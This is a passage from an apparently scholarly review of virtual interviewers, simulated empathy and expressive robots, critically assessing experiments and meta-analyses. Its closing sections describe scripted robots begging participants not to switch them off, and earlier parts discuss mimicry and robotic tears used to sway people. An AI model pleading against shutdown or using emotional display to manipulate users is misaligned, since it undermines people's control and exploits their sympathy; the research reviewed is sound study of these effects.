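### Ellie, an interviewer with a hundred lines

USC next built a character that could ask questions. SimSensei Kiosk, a system funded by the US military, interviews people about their mental health through a virtual woman called Ellie. It looks for signs of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress in their speech and movement, to help clinicians with a diagnosis. DeVault, Artstein and colleagues (2014) explain in *SimSensei Kiosk* how the team built it in three stages.

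The team that built Ellie, a virtual interviewer, began by recording 120 interviews between people, and noticed that good interviewers put much of their effort into showing that they were listening. In 140 further sessions, two hidden operators controlled Ellie, one choosing from 191 recorded lines and the other from 23 nods, smiles and similar movements. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz study. The team then wrote rules to replace the operators, and 91 people talked to the automatic version.

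The automatic Ellie has about 100 lines, 60 of them interview questions. The operators had sometimes said "wow!", but the team dropped such lines because the software could not analyze a story well enough to detect when it was surprising. The team also limited Ellie to nods and smiles while listening, reasoning that a missing reaction does less harm than a wrong one.

Rapport scores averaged 74 for the face-to-face interviews, 81 for the human-operated Ellie and 75 for the automatic one. The same people conducted the face-to-face interviews and operated Ellie, so they achieved more rapport through the character than in person. However, the three groups took part at different stages of the project and may have differed in other ways. People rated the automatic Ellie lower as a listener than the operated one (3.6 against 4.1 out of 5), and only 27.5% agreed that the automatic version was sensitive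 to their body language.

### Do people tell a computer more?

One explanation for the puppet's success is that people thought nobody was watching. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in *It's Only a Computer*, tested this in 2014. They told some participants that Ellie was a computer program and others that a colleague in the next room could see and hear them and was choosing Ellie's lines. Whatever they were told, Ellie was automatic for some participants and controlled by an operator for others.

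Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged (16.5 against 18.6 on the researchers' scale). They were also slightly less inclined to agree with implausibly flattering statements about themselves (56.3 against 59.8). Psychologists take agreement with such statements as a sign of trying to make a good impression. Who actually controlled Ellie made no difference to either score.

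Both effects are modest. The paper reports the first as 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about 0.4, and the second barely reached significance. The researchers also kept only about 145 of their 239 participants. They had to exclude some because an operator had found out what the participant believed, but they excluded many more for giving the wrong answer when asked who had controlled Ellie. People who doubt what an experimenter tells them may differ from people who accept it, so the remaining groups were no longer strictly random.

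Neither score measures how much people disclosed. In a fuller version published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Lucas and her colleagues added observers' ratings of the recordings. The observers rated people who believed they were talking to a computer as more willing to disclose, and these people also showed sadness more intensely. USC Today announced that people had been "more honest about their symptoms", and MD+DI (2014), a trade magazine for medical device makers, repeated the claim. But nobody checked the answers against medical records or any other source.

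The experiment also can't show that Ellie's face or sympathetic manner helped, because everyone saw the same character. A plain form on a screen might work as well or better. People disclose more on computer forms than to interviewers, and Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which, over time, patients tried harder to look good with a virtual human and less hard with a text system.

### Two designs for simulated empathy

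Simulated empathy is output that expresses understanding of or concern for a user's feelings, whatever does or does not lie behind it. Ellie does it with a simple rule, which attaches a sympathetic line to a detected feeling. The program looks up each word in a dictionary with about 117,000 entries, where a word can have several entries with different scores:

*valence of a word = average of (positive score − negative score) over its entries*

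It then averages the scores of the words in the answer. Ellie can say "I'm sorry" if the average falls below one threshold, or something like "That's great" if it is above another. The method handles phrases like "not bad" poorly, so the program treats any answer that contains a negation as neutral. It also treats answers of one or two words as neutral.

In an example from DeVault and colleagues, Ellie asked a participant "How have you been feeling lately?" and got the reply "Not good at all". Because the answer lasted less than four seconds, the program triggered the prompt "Can you tell me about that?" The participant then talked about getting out of prison and about a life that was not where it should be. The program detected negative words, and Ellie said "I'm sorry". The reply was fitting, although the program did not understand what the participant had described.

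An appraisal model is meant to explain why somebody feels as they do. It rests on the theory, associated with the psychologist Richard Lazarus, that emotions come from judging how events affect one's goals. Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella, who both worked on Ellie, had previously built such a model, called EMA. It represents what a character wants and believes, and assesses each event by whether it helps or hinders a goal, how likely it is, who caused it and whether anyone can change it. A harm that may still happen produces fear, a harm that has already happened produces sadness, and a harm blamed on somebody else produces anger. Gratch and Marsella used EMA mainly to give characters emotions of their own, but a program can apply the same criteria to a user's situation.

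Suppose someone tells Ellie, "The man who attacked me went to prison." The words are mostly negative, so the rule would probably produce "I'm sorry". An appraisal model that included the speaker's desire to be safe would classify this as good news.

The hard part is working out what the speaker wants, which is easiest in a narrow setting. The iCat, a robot that played chess with children, could infer a good deal about a child's feelings from the state of the game. Laura, an exercise adviser, had users choose their replies from a menu. People talking about their lives can say almost anything, which is largely why Ellie's designers settled for a shallow rule.

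### What language models changed

A large language model, trained on large amounts of text, can write a new reply to almost anything a person says. If it is told that the attacker is in prison, it may well answer that this must be a relief. Appraisal models were meant to make this kind of response possible, but a language model can produce it without a programmer listing anyone's goals. However, the designer can no longer control exactly what the character says, as was possible with Ellie's hundred lines.

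The model writes only words, so the character still needs a voice and a face. A typical system works as follows:

1. Software detects that the user has finished speaking and turns the speech into text.
2. The language model receives the conversation so far and writes a reply.
3. The same model or another one chooses an emotion label for the reply, such as "happy" or "sad".
4. A table converts the label into a facial expression or gesture.
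5. A speech synthesiser produces the voice and the timing for the lips.

*Real-time emotion generation in human-robot dialogue using large language models* (Mishra, Verdonschot and colleagues, 2023) tested the third and fourth steps on Furhat, a robot head with an animated face. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the dialogue so far and asked it to predict the emotion for the robot's next turn. Forty-seven people played a card-sorting game with the robot, which showed the predicted emotion, a mismatched one or none at all. When the face showed the predicted emotion, people found the robot more human-like and its emotions more appropriate, and they did better at the game. Wrong expressions therefore make the interaction worse, but the researchers produced the mismatches on purpose, so the study didn't measure how often such a system chooses the wrong expression by itself.

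Delay is the other common problem, because each step takes time and the first can take the longest. Many systems wait for a fixed period of silence before they treat a turn as finished. A short wait makes the robot interrupt people who have paused to think, while a long one delays every reply. Skantze and Irfan (2025), in *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction*, replaced the fixed wait with two models trained on human conversations. One estimates from the words whether a sentence is complete, and the other predicts from the sound who will be speaking moments later. The robot can then start preparing its answer before the person stops talking. In a test with 39 adults, a Furhat robot that used a language model for its replies interrupted less and answered sooner with these models than with a conventional system, and people preferred it.

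Reducing delay can make mismatched expressions more likely. If a robot starts talking before the model has finished generating the text, it has to choose a facial expression before the sentence is complete. Waiting for the full text gives the robot more to base the expression on, but the person sees a blank or frozen face in the meantime.

Language models can also control movement more directly. *Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models* (Mahadevan et al., 2024) describes a system in which a model reasons about how a person would act in a situation, such as acknowledging a passer-by without speaking, and then translates this into code for the robot's head, body and lights. People found the resulting behaviours competent and easy to understand. This approach gives designers many more behaviours than a table of labels, but it does not in itself make the behaviours faster.

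When a robot speaks better, people may find its non-verbal behavior more disappointing. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), Callie Kim, Christine Lee and Bilge Mutlu compared a robot with text and voice agents that used the same kind of model. The 32 participants expected more sophisticated non-verbal cues from the robot. Fluent speech seems to raise expectations, much as some designers in the 1990s feared a human figure would.

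### Faces that learn to move

Breazeal's team set Kismet's facial postures by hand, but Emo, a robot face from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Columbia University, learned its own. Emo has 26 motors under a soft silicone skin and a camera in each pupil. It first made random faces in front of a camera, and a neural network learned from the recordings which motor commands produce which expression. A second network learned from videos of people to recognise the slight changes that come before an expression. In *Human-robot facial coexpression* (2024), Yuhang Hu, Lipson and their colleagues reported that Emo could predict a smile about 840 milliseconds before the person smiled, early enough for the robot to smile at the same time.

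Anticipation matters because a robot that reacts only after it has seen a smile will always smile late. The result is good evidence that a machine can anticipate a smile, but it does not show whether people like or trust a robot more when it smiles along with them. Smiling along is also the wrong response to somebody who smiles out of embarrassment or to hide distress.

In January 2026 the same laboratory published work on a robot that learned lip movements by watching itself in a mirror and then watching videos of people talking and singing. The robot had trouble with sounds such as "b", which requires closing the lips, and "w", which requires puckering them.

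### Robots announced in 2026

Companies now sell expressiveness as a feature in its own right, usually before anyone outside the company has tested it. In October 2026 the South Korean company XYZ was taking advance orders for Deuce, a two-armed humanoid, at $29,900, or $39,900 with a mobile base, with a launch planned for the end of December. According to Seol (2026), in a Korean-language report for iNews24, designers create individual gestures in one program, and another combines them with facial expressions and sounds during a conversation, much as a speaker combines words using grammar. XYZ says this gives more than 3,000 combinations, but that figure doesn't measure how much of what the robot displays people can interpret. Breazeal at least tried to measure this for Kismet's handful of faces. XYZ has supplied ten of the robots to a training course and plans trials in shops and offices.

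Familiar is a furry four-legged robot whose makers include engineers from Disney, Boston Dynamics and iRobot, maker of the Roomba. Colin Angle, iRobot's former chief executive, showed a prototype in May 2026, and sales should begin in 2027. *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet* (Banino, 2026) reports the company's claims that the robot will learn its owners' routines and moods, nuzzle them when they are stressed and nudge them when they have stared at a phone for too long. To do this it would have to infer feelings from behaviour, which is much harder than displaying them, and the company has offered no test results. Its co-founder Ira Renfrew proposed judging the robot by whether owners end up "more connected to your life, not more attached to the machine". Testing that would take a months-long trial in people's homes, with a comparison group that had no robot.

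In September, *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* (Vătu, 2026) reported on a humanoid that can cry during an emotional conversation. Unlike Kismet's look of fear, tears do not help a robot to work. They signal a need for comfort, which a robot does not have, so their only function is to affect the person watching.

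## Laboratory experiments on expressive cues, one by one and pooled

Researchers isolate the effect of an expressive cue by comparing versions of a machine that differ only in that cue. Otherwise, if a crying robot moves people, the cause could be the crying, its voice, its story or its novelty.

Researchers usually express the result as a fraction of the normal spread in people's responses:

*effect size = (average with the cue − average without it) / standard deviation*

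By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect when each version has its own group:

*people per group = 16 / (effect size)²*

That comes to 64 people per group for a medium effect and 400 for a small one. An experiment needs fewer if everyone meets both versions, because each person serves as their own comparison. Many robot experiments are smaller than this, so they can easily miss a real effect. When they do detect one, they tend to overestimate it, because only a large measured difference can be distinguished from chance.

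### Copying a person's movements

People in conversation tend to copy each other's posture and gestures, usually without noticing. Psychologists call this the chameleon effect, and in earlier experiments volunteers thought more highly of an experimenter's accomplice who copied them than of one who did not. In *Digital Chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2005) tested whether a program could also win people over by copying them. In virtual reality, 69 students listened to a character argue that students should always carry identity cards on campus. The character repeated some listeners' head movements four seconds later, while for the others it reproduced those of a previous participant.

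The students who saw their own movements found the character more persuasive and rated its personality more favourably, although they had not noticed the copying. The comparison was well chosen because both groups saw real human movements, and the only difference was whether those movements were the listener's own. Gratch and colleagues later used the same logic to test the Rapport Agent. The program copied every movement without interpreting it.

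However, with about 35 students in each group, the experiment was likely to detect an effect only if it was about 0.7 or larger. If the true effect of copying is smaller, the experiment probably overstated it.

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported the researchers' suggestion that companies or others could use digital mimicry to manipulate people. A program can copy users as often and as subtly as its designers want, and some forms of copying are very hard to spot. In *Detecting Digital Chameleons*, Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) had pairs of people interact through a single dimension of movement and try to tell each other from a computer agent. When the agent copied them, they did significantly worse than chance, so they tended to mistake the copy of their own movements for the other person. In a second experiment, the agent copied head movements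 in three dimensions. People noticed this more often when it moved like a mirror image than when it copied them in other ways.

The effect on rapport has been less reliable. In 2016 the psychologists Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton reported two virtual-reality experiments. In the first, 50 people talked to two characters. Copying characters repeated the person's head and upper-body movements after one or three seconds. People felt more rapport with the copying characters, and the length of the delay made no difference. Hale and Hamilton registered their predictions and analysis for the second experiment in advance. Forty people of European or East Asian background each met four characters, two of which copied them. This time copying had no effect on rapport, trust ratings or behaviour in a maze task that measured trust. Whether a character appeared to share the participant's background also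 made no difference.

The second experiment deserves more weight than the first because the researchers committed to their analysis beforehand and so couldn't choose the most favourable one afterwards. It doesn't rule out an effect of copying, though. With forty people who each met both kinds of character, it had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45, but it could have missed a smaller one. The characters in these experiments held a conversation, whereas Bailenson and Yee's made a speech, and people may judge a speaker differently from a conversation partner.

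A more likely explanation for the mixed results is that copying everything after a fixed delay poorly imitates what people do. Four seconds after a nod, the speaker may have reached another sentence. Hamilton later worked with computer scientists on a character that followed patterns observed in real conversations. As Aburumman, Gillies and colleagues describe in *Nonverbal Communication in Virtual Reality*, it copied nods after about 0.6 seconds and also made the small, fast nods of an attentive listener. People liked and trusted this character more than one that didn't follow these patterns. But a fast nod signals attention whether or not it copies anything, so the result is better evidence for the benefits of natural nodding than for those of mimicry.

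### Words of sympathy

Jonathan Klein, Youngme Moon and Rosalind Picard tested a program that directly addressed users' feelings in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (2002). About 70 people played a computer game, which kept stalling for some of them. Each person then used one of three on-screen programs. One ignored how they felt, another let them vent, and the third asked about their frustration, reflected it back and expressed sympathy. Everyone then played again and could stop when they liked.

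People who had received sympathy played longer than those in either of the other groups. The program used only text and buttons, so sympathetic words can evidently have an effect without a face, a voice or anything else that resembles a person. The comparison with the venting program shows that a chance to complain was not enough to produce this effect.

Klein and his colleagues took the extra playing time as a sign that the sympathy had relieved people's frustration. That is plausible, since frustrated people tend to give up early. But people may also have kept playing out of politeness towards a computer that had been nice to them, as Reeves and Nass's work would predict. The difference matters because relieving frustration helps the user, whereas making people feel obliged to continue mainly helps whoever wants them to continue.

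In *Computers that Care* (2005), Scott Brave, Clifford Nass and Kevin Hutchinson had 96 people play blackjack alongside a character that appeared as a photographed face with written comments. They independently varied whether the character showed emotion about its own wins and losses and whether it showed emotion about the user's. Participants found characters that responded emotionally to the user's results more likeable, trustworthy and caring, and felt more supported by them. Emotion about the character's own results did not produce these benefits.

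So people do not respond well to a machine just because it displays emotion. Kismet's sadness at MIT was also about its own state and still made women feel guilty, but they had caused that sadness by scolding the robot. Nobody at the blackjack table was responsible for the character's bad cards.

Brave and his colleagues' result does not show how much of the benefit comes from sympathy and how much from attention, because a character that says it is sorry about a user's losing hand also shows that it is following their game. A third character that commented accurately but without sympathy on the user's cards would help to separate the two. The stakes were also low. "I'm sorry" is an adequate reply to a lost hand of cards, but the experiment does not show how people would respond if a machine said it after a bereavement.

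### The shape of an eye

Baby schema can prompt trust as well as care. People tend to trust others with baby-like faces, even where looks should be irrelevant. Studies of court cases have found that judges and juries convict baby-faced defendants less often.

Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, tested whether the same is true of a robot. They used Furhat, the robot head with a projected face, because software can change its features in seconds. The eyes were large or small and round or narrow, and the eyebrows were thin or thick, which gave eight faces. Each of 32 people at the University of Sheffield saw all eight and rated them on five statements, such as "I can trust the robot". These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7:

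| Eyes | Thin eyebrows | Thick eyebrows |
|---|---|---|
| Small and round | 4.55 | 4.38 |
| Large and round | 4.28 | 4.02 |
| Large and narrow | 4.01 | 3.87 |
| Small and narrow | 3.78 | 3.33 |

Participants also played a Trust Game, which economists use to measure trust through behaviour. The player receives tokens and decides how many to give a partner. Those tokens are multiplied, typically by three or four, and the partner chooses how many to return. A player who gives many tokens therefore gains with an honest partner and loses with a selfish one. In this version, the player never learned how many tokens each robot returned, so that one robot's response could not influence the next decision.

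Participants trusted round eyes more than narrow ones, both in their ratings (an average of 4.31 versus 3.75) and in the game. The effect sizes, calculated from the published statistics, were about 0.5 for the ratings and 0.4 for the game. Thin eyebrows were trusted slightly more, but the difference was not quite significant.

Eye size made no difference overall, which was more surprising because large eyes are the best-known part of baby schema. Large eyes helped a little when narrow and hurt when round. Participants described the large eyes as "very intense" or "alien in appearance", and Barrow and Moore suspect that they had stretched the face too far.

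This makes it doubtful that baby schema explains the preference for round eyes. Narrow eyes may have looked like a squint or a scowl, especially under thick eyebrows, which looked rather angular on Furhat's face. If so, people were reacting to what looked like hostility rather than to a mature face. An experimenter could test this by asking people what each face seems to feel before they decide whether to trust it.

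The design also made it easy to guess what the researchers were interested in, because players saw eight faces in a row that differed only in the eyes and brows, and rated trust on a slider each time. They risked little, since the only prize was a chance to win one of two £25 vouchers. The published figures match a calculation that treats the 256 sets of ratings as if each came from a different person, although 32 people gave eight each. Treating the ratings this way can make an effect look either more or less certain than it is.

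### Faces and voices for a robot cushion

Physical robots are expensive to alter, which is one reason so few experiments compare many designs. *Anime, Animal or Animal Crossing* (Yip and Macdonald, 2026) avoided this problem by using augmented reality. The robot was Qoobo, a furry cushion with a swinging tail but no face. Volunteers wore headsets that added one of five faces (animal, robot, emoji, anime or just a pair of eyes) and one of five sounds (cat noises, human vocal sounds, electronic noises, music or the nonsense speech of the video game *Animal Crossing*).

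Twenty-four people ranked the combinations by how clearly they expressed an emotion, how much empathy they aroused and how well they suited the robot. According to the University of Glasgow's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026), animal faces and anime faces did best. Faces conveyed emotion and created a connection better than sounds did. An earlier virtual reality experiment, *Evaluating Transferable Emotion Expressions for Zoomorphic Robots using VR Prototyping* (2024), also highlighted the importance of faces for pet-like robots. It suggested combining an easily read signal with one that reminds people of an animal.

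The volunteers said it was important to them to read the robot's emotions correctly, but this had little influence on which designs they preferred. They liked human sounds less than animal sounds, even though human sounds were easier to interpret. *Animal Crossing* speech ranked highly although nobody can understand it, and some felt it made the robot seem more intelligent.

Kismet's expressions had to be easy to read because the robot depended on people to move the toy or step back. A cushion made for companionship doesn't have to be as readable, and a little ambiguity may even leave its owner more room for imagination. Designers therefore can't assume that the most readable face will also be the most appealing, or rely on users to say which matters more.

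Twenty-four people are enough to narrow down a set of designs, but not to rank 25 combinations reliably. Pet owners were more inclined to treat the animal-like versions as real pets and the versions with robot faces as machines. Every face was shown on the same furry body, so the best design might be different for a plastic robot.

### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

The machines in all these experiments worked properly. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when an expressive robot behaves badly. They used Pepper, a humanoid about the height of a child, which a hidden operator controlled from a script.

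Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes an experiment in which fifty men spent two and a half hours in the laboratory. Half of them met an expressive Pepper robot that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh", while the other half met a Pepper that used the same script but stayed motionless. Each man had three sessions with the robot. They chatted for four minutes about subjects such as travel or music, and then made two decisions together. In one, the man picked the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. In the other, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's opinion and could then change his ranking.

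In the first two sessions, Pepper made sense. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the man to repeat himself and defended its choices with illogical reasons. The researchers measured trust with questionnaires and influence by how often the men switched to Pepper's suggestion. They also recorded activity at the front of the brain with a forehead sensor and measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva.

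The clearest result is that Pepper lost influence and trust after it made nonsensical errors in speech. Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* gives the robot's influence score as 0.25 before the errors and 0.10 after them. Reported trust also fell sharply for both versions of the robot, including the one that nodded and made eye contact.

The team also concluded that expressiveness can make errors "disproportionately damaging to trust", but the evidence for this is much less direct. In their own summary, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026), Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues report that errors reduced trust in the robot and its influence whether or not it was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how the brain responded to the errors. With the expressive robot, tighter coordination between two areas at the front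 of the brain was associated with higher oxytocin, higher oxytocin with lower trust, and lower trust with less influence. This chain did not appear with the motionless robot.

The team described the analysis behind this chain as exploratory, and there are good reasons to wait for a replication. With 25 men in each group, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, and by chance it can easily pass that mark in one group and miss it in the other, even if the true relationship is the same in both. The errors also always came in the last session, after the men had spent a long time with the robot. Further checks, some with a varied order, gave what the researchers called small support in the same direction.

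The oxytocin result attracted attention because the hormone has a reputation for promoting love and bonding, yet it rose as the robot misbehaved. The team interprets the rise as a sign of vigilance towards a partner who breaks social rules. Stress might explain it equally well, since being interrupted by a robot that talks nonsense is presumably somewhat stressful, whether or not people see it as a social partner. In *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels*, oxytocin fell in people who had contact with Paro, a robotic seal, and those with lower levels were more willing to meet it again. The paper cites several studies in which stress raised oxytocin, and suggests that Paro had put people at ease.

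The interpretation of the brain activity is also uncertain. Drexel's announcement compares the response to the expressive robot's errors with the response to a person who breaks a social norm. But the experiment had no human partner who made the same errors, and the brain areas involved are active in many kinds of thinking. *Perceived facial happiness during conversation correlates with insular and hypothalamus activity*, an earlier study, did compare human and robot partners, though for happiness rather than errors. It reports that activity in two brain regions important for social bonding rose with the happiness on a human partner's face, but not with the happiness on a robot's. People's response to a robot's expression can therefore differ from their response to a person's.

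The expressive Pepper differed from the motionless one in gaze, gestures, nods and murmurs all at once, so designers cannot learn from the experiment which of these to change. The experiment also included no women. Its practical advice to make the robot reliable first is still sound, because it is based on the fall in trust for both versions, not on the hormone measurements or brain scans.

### Combining the experiments

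Because single experiments are small and often disagree, researchers combine them in meta-analyses. Each result counts according to its precision:

*pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights*

*weight = 1 / (uncertainty of the result + variation between studies)*

Both quantities in the lower formula are variances. Large studies give more precise results and so get more weight. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, the second term grows and the weights become more equal.

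The broadest meta-analysis of anthropomorphic design is *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (2021), by Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch. They screened 4,856 abstracts and included 78 studies, with about 6,000 participants and 187 effects. The studies compared robots with more and less human-like features, such as a face, a name or human-like movement.

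Overall, human-like features had a medium positive effect. Most of the studies examined how people perceived the robot, and fewer examined their attitudes, feelings or behaviour. Roesler and her colleagues found no positive effect on perceived safety, empathy or task performance when they looked at these outcomes individually. The benefits were consistent for robots with a social purpose, but not for robots used in other fields.

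Across the pooled studies, robots that people perceived more favourably did not generally help them do better work, which matters most to anyone who buys a robot to get something done. Some experiments do find an effect on performance. People who sorted cards with Furhat, for example, did better when its face matched the conversation.

The finding on empathy does not necessarily contradict the guilt that women felt about scolding Kismet, because the meta-analysis compares robots with each other. People may feel for a robot that looks like a furry animal or a cartoon as readily as for one that looks human. If so, a more human design would not increase empathy, even when the robot arouses plenty of it. There may also have been too few studies of empathy to detect a modest difference.

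### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori argued in a short essay that making an object look more human increases people's affinity for it only up to a point. He drew a curve on which an industrial robot arouses little affinity and a toy robot with a face and limbs arouses more. When the likeness is close but imperfect, affinity drops steeply and turns into an eerie feeling, but it recovers by the time the curve reaches a healthy person. Mori called the dip the uncanny valley.

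Mori's best example was an artificial hand. At a glance it looks real, but someone who shakes it finds it cold and limp, and recoils. He thought movement would make the curve steeper, so that a moving corpse would be worse than a still one. He advised designers to aim for the first peak, where a machine is appealing and obviously not human, rather than for perfect realism. He based the curve on reflection and personal experience and had no measurements.

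Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, tried to supply them. They collected studies in which people had rated a real robot, or a picture or video of one, on the Godspeed questionnaire. This widely used questionnaire includes scales for human likeness and likeability, which correspond to the two axes of Mori's graph. They found 49 studies with 3,556 participants and 131 ratings of robots.

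To look for a valley, they fitted a curve that can rise, fall and rise again:

*likeability = a + b × likeness + c × likeness² + d × likeness³*

The fitted curve rose and then levelled off without dipping, but hardly any of the robots were human-like enough to be in the valley. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median score for human likeness was 2.61, and almost no scores were above 3.5. A third of the ratings were of a single model, Nao, a small plastic humanoid that is clearly a robot. Mara and colleagues concluded that the studies could neither confirm nor refute Mori's central claim.

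Even the levelling-off is uncertain, because it occurs about three quarters of the way along the scale, where data are scarce. Human likeness also explained only about 5% of the variation in likeability. Contrary to Mori's prediction, movement did not change the shape of the curve, but only 19 ratings were of motionless robots, and the people who coded the studies often disagreed about whether a robot had moved.

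A second meta-analysis seems to contradict the first. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables*, combined 72 studies designed to test for the valley and found a large effect, of 1.01. Small studies had reported suspiciously large effects, which often happens when journals prefer positive results. Excluding roughly the least precise quarter of the results reduced the effect to 0.68, which is still substantial. The pattern of significance levels also suggested that selective publication had not created the effect.

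Mara and colleagues included only real robots, while Diel and colleagues also included computer-generated faces, images that blend a robot with a person, and photographs with distorted features. Distorted faces produced the largest effect, 1.46. People are fairly certain to dislike a realistic face whose eyes have been enlarged until it looks wrong, but that is little evidence of where actual robots fall on Mori's curve. Studies that compared existing robots, characters and people test his claim more directly. Their overall effect was large, but only three of them standardised the pictures to rule out differences such as lighting and pose. In those three, the effect was 0.82, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 1.77.

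The size of the effect also depends on which side of the valley a study measures. The drop from the first peak to the bottom had an effect size of 0.64, and the climb from the bottom to a real human had one of 1.34. Any theory would predict that people prefer a real person to a flawed copy. Mori's distinctive claim is that they also prefer a less human-like figure to the flawed copy, and the evidence supports this too, though the effect is only about half as large.

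Psychologists have proposed many reasons why lifelike artificial figures can unsettle people. People may struggle to tell whether they are looking at a person or a machine. They may react to a mismatch, such as realistic skin around artificial eyes. The unease may have evolved to keep people away from disease, or a lifelike machine may remind them of death. In four studies, flawed images of realistic animals were also unsettling, with a very large effect size of 1.94. Explanations that apply only to human figures therefore seem incomplete. People may be disturbed by a fault in something that otherwise looks real.

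This would explain why people accept exaggerated features on drawn-looking faces. An anime face has enormous eyes and hardly any nose, but people don't compare it with a real one, and Yip said that volunteers did not find it uncanny on Qoobo. The stretched eyes on Furhat looked alien to people, perhaps because the rest of the face was fairly realistic. If so, a designer who wants exaggerated, baby-like features should make the whole face less realistic, which is close to Mori's original advice.

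### Pictures, small samples and single sessions

Robots are expensive and break down, so researchers often show people a picture, a video or a virtual model instead. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different*, examined whether this changes the results. They pooled results on three outcomes from experiments that compared a robot in the same room with the same kind of robot on a screen or in virtual reality. They expressed the difference as a correlation, where 0 means no difference.

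| Outcome | Results pooled | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the robot as human-like | 11 | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 |
| Sensing a social presence | 9 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 |
| Engagement | 9 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 |

None of the differences was significant, and Esterwood and colleagues concluded that virtual versions are viable alternatives to physical robots. That conclusion is reasonable for judgements of human likeness but goes too far for engagement, where the interval includes a correlation of −0.41, equivalent to a large effect of about 0.9. Results also varied between studies much more than chance would explain, so a physical body may matter in some situations and not in others. In an earlier meta-analysis, Roesler and colleagues found that physical robots had stronger effects on objective measures, such as behaviour, but not on people's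 opinions.

That difference is a problem for the field because most of its experiments measure opinions through ratings. Klein and his colleagues instead timed how long people played, and Topoglu and colleagues counted changed decisions. People may give the ratings they think the experimenter wants. Even sincere ratings may not predict what people do. The Glasgow volunteers, for example, overestimated how much readable emotions mattered to them.

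The participants are not typical of the people for whom companies build social robots. In the studies that Mara and colleagues collected, 79% of the samples consisted mainly of students or university staff. Few of the studies involved children or older people, who are the intended users of many tutoring and companion robots. The samples were also small, and half had 21 people or fewer. According to research on statistical methods that Mara and colleagues quote, an experiment with 20 people per group cannot reliably detect even that men are heavier than women.

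Most of these experiments also last a day or less, so the novelty effect may exaggerate the response to a smile or a nod. They may understate the response to other cues if people need time to learn what a particular robot's movements mean. Repetition may also change how people respond to sympathetic words. The people in Klein's experiment received sympathetic messages from the computer only once, and nobody tested how they would feel about the same phrases after a month of repeated crashes.

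## Experiments in which the machine asks for something

Volunteers can rate a robot as trustworthy without having to rely on it. Some researchers therefore have the machine plead, advise or give instructions, and record whether people comply. These experiments show more directly than ratings do whether imitating human expression can get people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. But people may also do what a robot asks out of sympathy, curiosity or politeness, or because a scientist put the robot there.

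### Pleading not to be switched off

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) had 49 people play Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with the iCat robot for eight minutes. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, which made either clever or poor suggestions. It was also either agreeable, asking politely whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn. The players knew from their instructions that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards with a dial, which would erase its memory and personality forever. When the order came over a walkie-talkie, the robot began to beg. As the player turned the dial, the robot's speech slowed down and stopped.

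Everybody switched it off. The researchers excluded 11 people, mostly because of a software error, and compared how long the other 38 took:

| Robot's suggestions | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Clever | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people see a clever, agreeable robot as more alive, but they inferred this from the delay itself. The longest average delay comes from only eight people, whose times varied so much that one or two slow players could account for much of it. The delay also included the time the robot spent begging, so some players may have waited only to let an agreeable robot finish speaking. Because the robot begged in all four versions, the experiment can't show what effect the begging had.

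In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) varied whether a robot begged to be left on. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering simple questions with Nao, a small plastic humanoid. The robot joked and talked about itself with some of them, claiming for example to have eaten a pizza as big as itself, and kept to the task with the others. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. With 43 of the participants, the robot replied "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

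Thirteen of those 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. The samples are small, so the true share who would leave the robot on after its plea could be from about 19% to 45%, but the difference between the groups is too large to be explained by chance. The robot's earlier manner had no detectable effect on the decision, although it made the robot more likeable, and people who liked the robot more reported slightly more stress afterwards.

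Some of the 14 people who left the robot on gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, six did not want to act against its will, three said they had been given a free choice, two were curious whether it would go on interacting, and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

The main alternative explanation is that people responded to the request in the plea rather than to its emotion. They had just heard that the system was saving their data, so a robot that calmly asked them to leave it on might have persuaded just as many. Participants who did switch the robot off took longest (14.4 seconds on average) when a previously businesslike robot suddenly pleaded, compared with 6.2 seconds when a chatty one did. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the outburst puzzled people because it contradicted their impression of the robot.

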